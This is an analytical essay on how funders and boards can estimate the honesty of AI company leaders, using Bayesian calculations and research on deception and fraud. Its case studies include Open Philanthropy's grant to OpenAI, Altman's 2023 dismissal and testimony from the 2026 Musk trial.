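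The same data allow a check on this arithmetic. When half the statements are lies, the odds that a statement is true start at 1, so by Bayes' rule, about 54% of the statements judges believe should be true and about 55% of those they reject should be lies. The measured figures were 54% and 56%.

These numbers describe strangers judging single statements, so applying them to a judgment of character is only an illustration. The real ratio could be lower, because dishonest leaders tell the truth most of the time and a funder may hear no lies over dinner. It could be higher, because a dinner gives the funder more time to judge than the 52 seconds of a typical recorded statement.

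### How sure a funder needs to be

In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist Coleman treats trusting someone as a bet. In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned a banker at the London firm Hambros on a Friday afternoon because an Amsterdam shipyard wouldn't release his ship without £200,000 in cash. The banker arranged the payment within minutes without a contract, relying only on the shipowner's honesty and ability to repay.

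Let p be the probability that the other party behaves well, B the gain if they do, and L the loss if they don't, both compared with refusing. Trusting pays on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × L

which rearranges to

p > L/(L + B)

If the shipowner's future business was worth £10,000 to Hambros, the bank was risking twenty times what it could gain, and the banker needed to be at least 95% sure of repayment. A company that gives an AI developer access to its customers' private data could easily face a similar ratio of possible loss to gain. L should include the customers' losses as well as the company's, or the threshold will be too low.

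A funder who starts at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 5 to reach 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. Likelihood ratios multiply when the pieces of evidence are independent, so the funder would need about twelve good impressions with a ratio of 1.15 each.

Real impressions aren't independent, because a manner that misleads people at one dinner will probably mislead them at the next. Suppose half of all dishonest leaders come across exactly as honest ones do. Good impressions can then rule out at most the other half, so their combined ratio can't exceed 2. Even after a year of weekly dinners with the chief executive, the funder could be no more than 89% confident that the chief executive is honest.

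Coleman points out that people look for information to move their estimate well above or below the threshold. A single meeting seldom does this. If a good meeting leaves the funder at 82% and a bad one at 77%, the meeting can change the decision only when the threshold lies between those figures, which happens when L is between 3.3 and 4.6 times B. If L is below that range, the funder should go ahead even after a bad meeting, and if L is above it, the funder should refuse even after a good one.

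The reasoning so far treats an honest leader as a guarantee that the company will behave well, which is too generous. Suppose a company behaves well when it matters 90% of the time if its leader is honest and 50% of the time if the leader is dishonest. An 80% chance that the leader is honest then gives an 82% chance that the company will behave well, and the successful dinner raises this to 83%. Even certainty that the leader is honest would raise it only to 90%, which is below the threshold.

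### Repeating the calculation with better evidence

The accuracy of character ratings is reported as a validity, which the funder has to convert into a likelihood ratio. The conversion here assumes that ratings and honesty follow a joint bell curve, that the most honest 80% of leaders count as honest, and that any rating above average is good. With a validity of .42, about 56% of honest leaders and 26% of the others would get a good rating, a likelihood ratio of 2.1. Each calculation in the table starts from an 80% chance that the leader is honest.

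| Evidence | After a good result | After a bad result | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a stranger believes a statement | 82% | 77% | Measured, for single statements |
| A stranger's rating (validity .12) | 83% | 77% | Measured for Agreeableness, assumed for honesty |
| A long-standing colleague's rating (.31) | 87% | 73% | Measured for Agreeableness, assumed for honesty |
| A structured interview (.42) | 89% | 71% | Measured for job performance, assumed for honesty |
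| A search of court records | 83% | 47% | Measured, for chief executives and detected fraud |
| A search of misconduct records | 85% | 44% | Measured, for financial advisers |
| One promise that was costly to keep | 89% | 57% | Assumed: honest leaders keep 80% of them, dishonest leaders 40% |

The court-record figures come from Davidson and colleagues, who compared 109 companies caught committing fraud with 109 similar companies. Of the chief executives at the fraudulent companies, 20% had a legal record, compared with 4.5% at the other companies. A record therefore multiplies the odds that a chief executive is dishonest by about 4.4, while a clean record multiplies the odds of honesty by only about 1.2 (95.5/80). Twelve chief executives at the fraudulent companies had committed serious offences such as drug felonies or domestic violence, and none at the other companies had.

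The ratio of 4.4 is uncertain because it is based on about 27 people with records, and the researchers warn against drawing conclusions about the size of the effect. Accounting Today's *Executives' Off-the-Job Behavior Could Indicate Fraud* reports that an earlier version of the research found a lower ratio, with fraud about 120% more probable under chief executives with a record. If the true ratio were 2, a legal record would lower the 80% to 67%.

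There is much more data on financial advisers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) uses the records of about 1.2 million US advisers. It counts as misconduct only matters resolved against the adviser, such as regulatory offences and customer disputes that the customer won. About 7.3% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and they were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. So about 36% of those who offend in a given year already have a record (five times 7.3%), compared with about 7% of everyone else. A record therefore multiplies the odds of future misconduct by about 5, while a clean record multiplies the odds of good conduct by about 1.5.

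No single good result in the table reaches 95%, but several together could. If they were independent, a good rating from a colleague, a good structured interview and a clean court record would raise the 80% to 94%, and adding one promise kept at a sacrifice would raise it to 97%. If the colleague was thinking of that same promise, the rating and the promise would overlap, and the figure would be lower.

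An unusually high score should also raise the figure more than one just above average. A founder who scored in the top tenth on a structured interview would reach about 96% if the interview's validity for honesty were .42, but 88% if it were .18. Even a top-tenth rating from a stranger would give less than 86%.

### How the answer changes with the starting point and the stakes

The table below gives the combined likelihood ratio a funder needs, which is L/B divided by the starting odds.

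| Probability before the evidence | L is 2 × B (threshold 67%) | L is 5 × B (83%) | L is 20 × B (95%) | L is 100 × B (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 80% | None needed | 1.25 | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | None needed | None needed | 2.2 | 11 |
| 95% | None needed | None needed | 1.05 | 5.3 |

One good impression, with a ratio of 1.15, is enough in only one of the cells where the funder needs any evidence, and in that cell the funder was already 95% sure. At stakes of 100 to 1, even that funder would need a ratio above 5. Reducing L is often easier than finding such evidence. If the funder pays a grant in five equal stages and can stop at any time, it can lose at most a fifth of the money at each stage. Staging doesn't help with losses that come all at once, such as the theft of a powerful model.

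### Why a documented lie counts for more than a pleasant dinner

Suppose that 2% of honest leaders and 20% of dishonest ones have told a serious lie that documents can prove. These figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. Finding such a lie multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 10 and lowers the probability that the leader is honest from 80% to 29%. Finding none multiplies the odds of honesty by only 98/80, or about 1.2, and raises that probability from 80% to 83%. The funder would need about seventeen independent pleasant dinners to offset one documented lie.

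People's reactions follow the same pattern. In 1987 the psychologists Skowronski and Carlston reported that immoral acts produced stronger judgments of character than moral ones, and argued that this was because immoral acts are more informative. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* reviews other explanations. A kind act may serve a hidden purpose or meet a social expectation. Since society discourages harmful acts, people are more inclined to blame them on character. Both explanations for a kind act could apply to a chief executive at dinner with a funder, who has a motive to be charming and is expected to be polite.

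How strongly people should react to a leader's lie depends on how often honest and dishonest leaders tell such lies, not on how strongly people do react. The records of executives and advisers are better evidence of those rates than studies of impressions. For both groups, a bad record changes the probability of dishonesty far more than a clean one does.

The asymmetry is weaker for minor lapses. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* argues that when the traits and acts are moderate, people more readily expect a moral person to behave immorally than an immoral person to behave morally. It attributes this to self-protection, because wrongly expecting good behaviour from an immoral person is the more dangerous mistake. If honest leaders do exaggerate sales figures nearly as often as dishonest ones, an exaggeration has a ratio close to 1, and a funder should mostly ignore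 it. A funder should assign large ratios only to lies that honest leaders hardly ever tell, such as denying a failed safety test to someone relying on the result.

Liking a leader can also distort how people weigh these facts. *The boundary conditions of the liking bias in moral character judgments* argues that information about someone's moral conduct should limit this bias, because this information has the most influence on how people form and revise impressions. This is another reason to read a leader's record before having dinner with them.

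### When nobody has complained

Funders often take comfort from hearing nothing bad about a leader. The more likely they would be to hear about real misconduct, the more comfort this justifies.

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud at large American companies is detected. After the scandal at Enron, one of Andersen's clients, its other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors became suspicious of them. The researchers compared how much past misconduct came to light at these companies and at companies with other auditors, and concluded that only about a third of fraud is detected in normal times. That estimate is probably too high, because even the extra scrutiny must have missed some fraud.

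If honest companies never attract false accusations, the ratio for silence is 1 divided by two-thirds, or 1.5, and the 80% becomes 86%. Silence is better evidence than a good impression over dinner, but it depends on people being free to report what they know. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They found that employees, the media and industry regulators were important in exposing them, and that detection did not rely on the obvious candidates (investors, auditors and the securities regulator).

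Suppose a developer's staff have signed agreements not to criticise it, or have seen colleagues lose their jobs after talking to outsiders, so the chance of detection falls from a third to a tenth. The ratio for silence then drops to 1.1, and the 80% rises only to 82%, or not at all if nobody could ever speak.

### Is the starting probability just a guess?

The 80% is the least reliable number in these calculations. Krueger, Grüning and Aizenberg argue that trusting someone involves uncertainty rather than risk, because nobody knows the probability that the other person will honor the trust, and people can only estimate it roughly. Coleman likewise says that this probability is often the least well known of the three quantities.

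Rough estimates can still be based on evidence. Dyck and colleagues estimate that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a plausible range of 7% to 14%. This counts alleged fraud, because companies nearly always settle such cases. They also estimate that 41% misrepresent their accounts in some way, not counting clerical errors. A funder might therefore start with a probability of about 90% that a company will avoid fraud this year, but only about 60% that its accounts are accurate. AI developers may be better or worse than these companies, and nobody has comparable figures for broken safety promises.

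A funder who can't choose a starting probability can work backwards from the decision. With stakes of 20 to 1, someone who goes ahead because of one good meeting must have had odds of at least 20/1.15, or about 17, beforehand, which is a probability of nearly 95%. The funder can then ask what justified so much confidence before the meeting. If nothing did, the good meeting isn't enough reason to go ahead.

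Leaving the numbers unstated also has a drawback. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) let people either keep $5 or hand it to someone who might return $10, and told them the chance that this person was trustworthy. People's willingness to trust depended less on this chance than their willingness to enter a lottery with the same odds did. At a 46% chance, handing over the money would lose money on average, but people were more willing to gamble on a person than on the lottery.

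### What refusing costs

A funder who refuses an honest developer may lose a useful project, and the developer may take money from someone who asks for fewer safeguards. The threshold already includes the lost project, as B. If refusing also does harm of its own, call it C, the threshold falls to

(L − C)/(L + B)

With L at 20 times B and C at 4 times B, the confidence needed to go ahead drops from 95% to 76%. A funder who is 80% confident should then go ahead, even if the dinner goes badly. The harm from refusing is a good reason to accept more risk, but it is a claim about the stakes, so funders need separate evidence for it, especially since a developer looking for money has a strong incentive to say that its rivals are worse.

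People can also refuse too often because they hate being betrayed. In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) offered participants a choice between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid $15 or $8. By the threshold formula, the gamble is worthwhile if the chance of getting $15 is above 29%. On average, participants required at least a 32% chance when a lottery decided the result and 54% when another person did, although the payments were the same. Individuals may reasonably accept a lower expected payment to avoid feeling betrayed, but a foundation trying to protect the public should probably not count its staff's hurt feelings as part of L.

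Mistaken refusals are also hard to correct. *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (Denrell, 2005) shows that bad first impressions can last simply because people avoid those they dislike and so learn nothing more about them. A funder who wrongly refuses a founder may never see evidence of the mistake, whereas one who wrongly trusts a founder probably will. With little effort, a funder can stay in touch and check the founder's later promises against what happened, which lets the founder earn trust without the funder taking the whole risk first.

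### Choosing between rival developers

Sometimes a funder or customer is going to work with a developer regardless and only has to choose which one. How the developers compare then matters more than whether each one meets the threshold, and even weak evidence about honesty is worth using if getting it takes no extra money or effort. Comparing two leaders also cancels out some of the judge's bias, since a trusting person will be trusting towards both. This works only if the judge sees them in similar conditions, because people believe more of what they hear face to face.

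The gain is small, though. By the two-person rule, a stranger's impression with a validity of .12 picks the more honest of two people 54% of the time, and a method with a validity of .42 does so 64% of the time. Often the choice makes no difference, because both leaders are honest or neither is. If each has an 80% chance of being honest, only 32% of pairs include one honest leader and one dishonest one. Choosing whichever made the better impression raises the chance of ending up with an honest leader from 80% to 81%. Using structured interviews instead would raise it to about 85%, if they measure honesty as accurately as they measure job performance.

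Differences in the checks on each company can easily outweigh a difference in how honest their leaders seem. Suppose one chief executive seemed honest and the other seemed to be lying, so that the chances they are honest are 82% and 77%, and the chances of betrayal are 18% and 23%. If the second company accepts terms that would cut the loss from a betrayal by a quarter, such as tighter limits on the data it can see, the two choices are about equally good.

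## Funders, boards and business partners

Some people who had to decide how far to trust an AI developer have publicly explained their reasons. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, published its case for funding OpenAI. Former OpenAI directors and executives, and the head of its main business partner, later testified under oath about the board's attempt to remove the company's chief executive.

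### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million, spread equally over three years, to OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board, help oversee its work on safety and governance, and visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected this partnership to do more good than the money.

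Most of Open Philanthropy's case for funding OpenAI had little to do with anyone's character. It thought that AI capable of transforming the world might arrive within 20 years, and that OpenAI would probably be extremely important if it did. But the plan depended on OpenAI's leaders being willing to listen, and Open Philanthropy thought they appeared "highly value-aligned" with it. OpenAI had at first emphasised distributing AI widely, which Open Philanthropy thought might be dangerous. OpenAI had since published material closer to Open Philanthropy's view, and Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

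Shared values don't guarantee integrity, though, since someone who sincerely wants AI to be safe can still break a promise to a funder.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy said it relied largely on its technical advisers to judge which organisations led the field. It also talked to other AI laboratories and safety groups, but some of its advice about OpenAI may well have come from people who worked there. Employees know things that outsiders can't find out, but they also have reasons to think well of their employer. Disclosing the conflict lets readers allow for it, but the funder still has to decide how much to discount the advice. According to its *Relationship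 Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy stopped publishing such ties by default that August, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees.

The grant soon attracted criticism. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI didn't seem to need the money, so it must have wanted the endorsement. That premise looks weaker now. OpenAI's backers had announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million in donations, and the $30 million grant would be nearly a quarter of that. Hoffman was still right that the grant worked as an endorsement. Other donors and job applicants could reasonably take it as a sign that careful people had vetted OpenAI's leaders, when the funder had mostly checked whether those leaders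 agreed with its views.

Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally each year and more thoroughly after three. It would ask whether the partnership had changed anything, whether OpenAI still led the field, and how well the two organisations' views matched. It did not plan to ask whether OpenAI had kept a particular promise. Because $10 million was due each year, Open Philanthropy could have written down a few promises and made the next payment depend on OpenAI keeping them.

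One obvious condition would have been that OpenAI stay a nonprofit. It set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, before the three-year grant ended. Karnofsky was on the board by then, so Open Philanthropy already had some influence over such decisions, but a written condition would have given it influence that didn't depend on a single director.

Even a director who visits every week may not hear what colleagues think of each other. In September 2017, six months after the grant, OpenAI's founders were arguing over who would run a possible for-profit company. Two of them, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote to Sam Altman that they had not trusted his judgments during the negotiations, and asked whether developing AI was truly his main motivation. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that a lawyer read from the message at a trial nearly nine years later. A funder relying on shared values would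 have wanted to know that two of Altman's cofounders had questioned his motives, even though their message doesn't accuse him of lying.

It is hard to tell what the board seat achieved. A commenter in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalled that Altman had offered it as a casual, friendly invitation, not in exchange for the grant. The discussion also includes the view that Karnofsky kept safety and governance on the agenda, but that a director's influence is hard to show. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, when Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, co-founded a rival company.

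### Anthropic's early backers

That company was Anthropic, which the Amodeis started with five other people from OpenAI. Its first backers came largely from the same circles. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who became a major donor to AI safety research, led a $124 million round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. Christiano later became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Karnofsky joined the company's staff in 2025.

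Tallinn backed Anthropic without trusting it completely. He told the news site Semafor in 2023 that Anthropic cared more about safety than other AI companies, but that he wasn't sure anyone should be doing such dangerous work.

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, led Anthropic's second funding round, of $580 million, in 2022. Dario Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that he had seen enough warning signs to give Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and keep him off the board. Amodei also said that Bankman-Fried's conduct turned out to be far worse than he had imagined, but this misjudgment mattered much less than it might have because the shares carried no votes. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy managers sold the shares for more than $1.3 billion and never had a say in how Anthropic was run.

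AI safety researchers disagree about how far to trust Anthropic's leaders. Many have worked or lived with people who run the company, and some rate it above its rivals largely because of what they know about those people privately. Others call this a weak basis for trust. Mikhail Samin argued in a 2025 essay, *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*, that leaders' good intentions are no substitute for arrangements that bind the company.

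Private knowledge of a leader's character is evidence for the person who has it. Friends judge character far better than strangers, and someone who has shared an office with an executive for years may have seen them make a sacrifice that the company can't discuss. But friends mostly learn how a leader treats friends, and many of the people who know Anthropic's executives best also work for the company or own its shares.

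The evidence is much weaker for anyone who hears it secondhand. Suppose that 95% of an honest leader's friends would vouch for the leader, and 70% of a dishonest leader's friends would too. A friend's endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which raises the probability that the leader is honest from 80% to 84%. People who came to think worse of the leader may also no longer be among those a funder hears from. The disputed assurances about Anthropic's releases show another weakness of private knowledge, since the people who remember them can't agree on the wording.

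### How venture investors judge founders

Venture capitalists, who specialise in investing in young companies, judge founders as part of their work. In *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (2020), Gompers, Gornall and colleagues surveyed 885 of them. Of those surveyed, 95% called the management team an important factor in choosing investments, and 47% called it the most important. Their firms spent an average of 118 hours investigating a company before investing and called about ten references.

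Investors also act on this preference. Bernstein, Korteweg and Laws (2017) ran an experiment with about 4,500 investors on AngelList, a website that matches investors with young companies. They emailed investors about 21 companies and randomly varied which facts each investor saw. Investors were more likely to follow up when they saw that the founders had strong backgrounds, but information about sales or existing backers had little effect on the average investor. The founder information covered things like education and past employers, so it was evidence of competence rather than integrity.

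A founder's manner can mislead investors. In *Persuading Investors*, Hu and Ma used software to score the faces, voices and words in more than a thousand recorded pitches. Founders who seemed more positive and enthusiastic were more likely to get funding, but among funded companies, theirs later performed worse. The study measured business success rather than honesty, but it suggests that professional investors also give too much weight to a founder's manner.

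Founders may also leave before a correct judgment of them proves useful. Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2009) followed 50 companies from their early business plans until after they went public. The companies mostly stayed in the same line of business but replaced many of their managers.

Venture investors write contracts that protect them if their judgment is wrong. Kaplan and Strömberg (2003) examined 213 investments in 119 companies and found that investors negotiated separately over profits, votes, board seats and the right to be paid first if the company failed. Many of these rights depended on the company's performance. If it did badly, the investors typically took full control, and if it did well, the founder kept or gained control. A funder could tie control to safety promises in the same way, though a broken promise is harder to measure than a missed sales target.

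### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three worked for the company: Altman, its chief executive; Brockman, its president; and Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On 17 November, Sutskever and the outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft. On 21 November, OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats.

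In a 2024 podcast, Toner gave examples of what the directors had meant. She said they learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Altman said he strongly disagreed with her recollection. OpenAI said he had no financial interest in the fund.

More evidence came from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, who accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. They denied it. As Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, Toner testified that the dismissal resulted from a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than from any single incident. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo accusing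 Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described similar behaviour. She testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, and that he was at times deceptive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, a former board member, recalled that the board was extremely concerned that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without any communication with it. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

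Altman rejected the accusations. He testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The Mendocino Voice reports that under cross-examination he attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

### Did colleagues know more than outsiders?

Altman's colleagues clearly had information that outsiders lacked, and more than any investor could have learned from dinners with him. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever spent about a year collecting evidence for the board and had long discussed Altman's removal with Murati.

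But the colleagues' accounts overlapped. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, shows that Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's 52-page memo. One section of the memo accused Altman of lying to her about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about sending a new model to a safety board. Sutskever had not asked Kwon, and he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had supported or opposed this.

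Another passage alleged that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was repeating a conversation with a third executive, and he never checked it with that person. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, said in 2024 that the firm had not fired Altman but had asked him to choose between Y Combinator and OpenAI.

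Several people's accounts are weaker evidence when they rely on the same source. Suppose a colleague is three times as likely to complain if a leader is dishonest as if the leader is honest. Two independent complaints multiply the odds of dishonesty by nine, but if the second colleague only repeats the first, the two complaints together multiply the odds by only three. Some of Sutskever's evidence was firsthand, however. He testified that Altman had told him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run. Murati described the same kind of behaviour from her own experience, and two firsthand reports of a specific habit are better evidence than many statements that someone is untrustworthy.

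Even so, a leader might tell people different things to manipulate them, or to avoid conflict by letting everyone leave a meeting thinking they have won. Either motive would make the leader's assurances unreliable, which is what a funder mainly needs to know, though only the first involves a plan to deceive.

The witnesses' interests could bias their accounts in either direction. Murati and Sutskever now run their own AI companies, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats in the dispute. But Sutskever testified that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that the company was probably paying his legal fees, which gave him reasons to be gentle.

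The employees' letter is weaker evidence about Altman's honesty than the number of signatures suggests. Most employees had probably dealt with him far less than Murati had, and they stood to lose a great deal if the company collapsed, including a planned sale of their shares. People can also think a leader is deceptive and still judge that removing them would be worse than keeping them. Sutskever signed the letter and later explained that he was trying to save the company, and Murati wanted Altman to stay despite her complaints.

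### Could anyone act on it?

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and some had wanted to but lacked the opportunity. Sutskever had considered dismissing him for at least a year but waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He sent his memo only to the outside directors, with whom he had been discussing the dismissal. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear, and he sent it using a form of disappearing email because he worried it might leak.

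This secrecy made it difficult to check the allegations. The memo named people the directors could speak to, but Sutskever knew of no effort to do so. Asked why he hadn't spoken to those people himself, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He also said the episode had taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge, and that secondhand knowledge should lead to further investigation.

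Without checked evidence, the board struggled to explain itself to the people whose support it needed. Murati pressed directors for a fuller justification. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had no warning of the dismissal and couldn't get specifics afterwards. Nadella offered to hire Altman and Brockman. The American Bazaar reports that within 24 hours Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could employ them and much of OpenAI's staff. This offer made it far less risky for employees to threaten to leave, and the directors might soon have been in charge of a company with hardly any staff.

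Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal. The board might have learned otherwise by asking a few trusted managers beforehand, though that would have risked alerting Altman. Lawyers working for the outside directors could have interviewed the people named in the memo under a promise of confidentiality. The dismissal might still have been reversed, but the directors would have had either stronger evidence to show Nadella and Murati or a reason to drop the weaker claims.

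OpenAI commissioned that kind of investigation only after Altman had returned. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents in about three months. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal, and that the directors acted without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It concluded that they had the right to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board expressed full confidence in him.

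The summary leaves the main question about candour open. Conduct that doesn't require dismissal can still justify it, and WilmerHale concluded that the old board's announcement, which complained about Altman's candour, had accurately described the directors' reasons. It also found that the decision didn't arise from worries about product safety or OpenAI's finances. The directors' complaint that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them would matter for safety even if no particular product worried them at the time, though some readers took the finding as clearing him. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders can't see whether WilmerHale thought Altman had misled anyone.

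The independence of those who oversaw the review is also open to some question. Altman testified that he would return only if a new board that "would work with me" replaced the old one. The special committee that hired WilmerHale came from this new board. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, he said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. Toner and McCauley were less satisfied. Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) reports that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

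The trial didn't settle the matter either. Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) quotes the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, as telling lawyers that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe". But OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that after two hours the jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their advisory verdict and dismissed the claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on the allegations themselves. Musk said he would appeal.

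The dispute also shows how personal ties can weaken the position of people who have to act. During Sutskever's deposition, a lawyer for OpenAI asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei, and brief talks that November about merging OpenAI with Anthropic. None of this shows that Toner acted for a rival, but ties that had helped Open Philanthropy get close to OpenAI in 2017 gave the company's lawyers a way to question Toner's motives years later.

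### What business partners secured by contract

Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and its protections were mainly commercial. Nadella wrote in a 2022 email that he didn't want Microsoft to end up like IBM, which had relied on Microsoft's software for its personal computers and lost its lead. GeekWire reports that he therefore wanted access to the partnership's technology while Microsoft kept building its own expertise. A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion.

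These rights would have left Microsoft with usable technology even if OpenAI had fallen apart. They gave it no vote on the board and, evidently, no right to advance notice when the board dismissed the chief executive. Its influence that week came from being able to hire OpenAI's staff. Microsoft later took a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in 2024. Nadella also objected to two possible new directors because of their ties to competitors and suggested another who later joined the board. He testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them.

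Microsoft's contract with OpenAI originally let OpenAI's board decide when the company had achieved artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work. OpenAI had a strong interest in that decision because Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology once the board said the company had achieved it. In October 2025 the companies replaced trust in the board with outside evaluation, agreeing that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any such announcement. Funders could use the same kind of outside check for safety thresholds, where the developer also has an interest in the result.

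Less is public about the contracts between Anthropic and its largest partners.

| Partner | How it paid at first | Publicly known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024 | A minority stake with no board seat; Anthropic agreed to use Amazon's cloud and chips |
| Google | $500 million in 2023, with a commitment to add $1.5 billion over time | By early 2025, a stake of 14%, limited to 15%, with no votes, board seat or observer |

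Amazon and Google had billions of dollars at stake and almost no formal control over Anthropic's leaders. This may have suited all three companies, since Anthropic wanted independence and competition authorities were examining both deals. The public terms protect the partners' access to technology and to customers for their computing services. None of these terms would help a member of the public harmed by an unsafe model, so a large partner's investment doesn't show other funders that anyone has dealt with that risk.

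### Protections a funder could ask for

Funders can take some precautions without the developer's agreement, while others require a strong bargaining position.

| Precaution | Support for it | Bargaining power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential interviews with former colleagues | Evidence that people who know someone well judge character better than strangers | Very little |
| A written prediction before meeting the founder | Evidence that free interviews can make predictions worse; reasoning that writing first limits this | None |
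| Payment in stages | Mostly reasoning, and common practice among venture investors | Little for a donor, more for an investor whom the founder could replace |
| Information rights | Some evidence, about business success rather than honesty | Moderate |
| Power to stop a release or remove a leader | Reasoning, with OpenAI's case as a warning | A great deal |

In the interviews, a funder should ask how each person knows what they report, because several people may be repeating one source. Altman's colleagues complained that he told different people different things. Talking to one person wouldn't reveal this, so a funder could ask several former colleagues separately what the leader told them about the same decision, and compare the answers.

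A written prediction should name an event and a deadline, such as "80% that the developer publishes its test results before the next release". After the meeting, the funder writes down a new probability without changing the old one. Once the outcome is known, the funder can score both by squaring the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the developer kept the promise and 0 if it didn't. A lower score means the prediction was closer to the result.

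Suppose a pleasant meeting raises the estimated chance that a developer will keep a promise from 80% to 90%. The score then improves from .04 to .01 if the developer keeps it, but worsens from .64 to .81 if it doesn't. Raising the estimate therefore improves the score on average only if developers keep such promises more than 85% of the time. One case proves little, but a foundation that compared the scores from before and after the meeting for every grant would eventually find out whether its staff's meetings made their predictions better or worse.

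Payment in stages works best when each payment depends on something an outsider can verify. A funder who can stop only after "losing confidence" in the leader is again relying on an impression, and will find it awkward to stop paying someone it likes.

The evidence for information rights comes from a study of air travel. Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend (2016) found that when new airline routes shortened the journey between venture investors and companies they already owned shares in, those companies became more innovative and more likely to succeed. The investors had chosen the companies before the routes opened, so the improvement probably came from closer involvement rather than better selection. For a funder worried about candour, the most useful rights would probably be to speak to staff without the chief executive present and to see the same test results as the board.

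The power to stop something is useful only if its holder would be willing to use it. Suppose a director values a company's work at 100 and thinks that dismissing its leader has a 50% chance of destroying that work. The expected loss is 50, so the director will tolerate a lot of bad conduct before dismissing the leader. The loss from delaying one release might be 2. A right to delay a release until directors have seen the test results is therefore a more credible threat than a right to dismiss the chief executive, and a developer may also be more willing to grant it.

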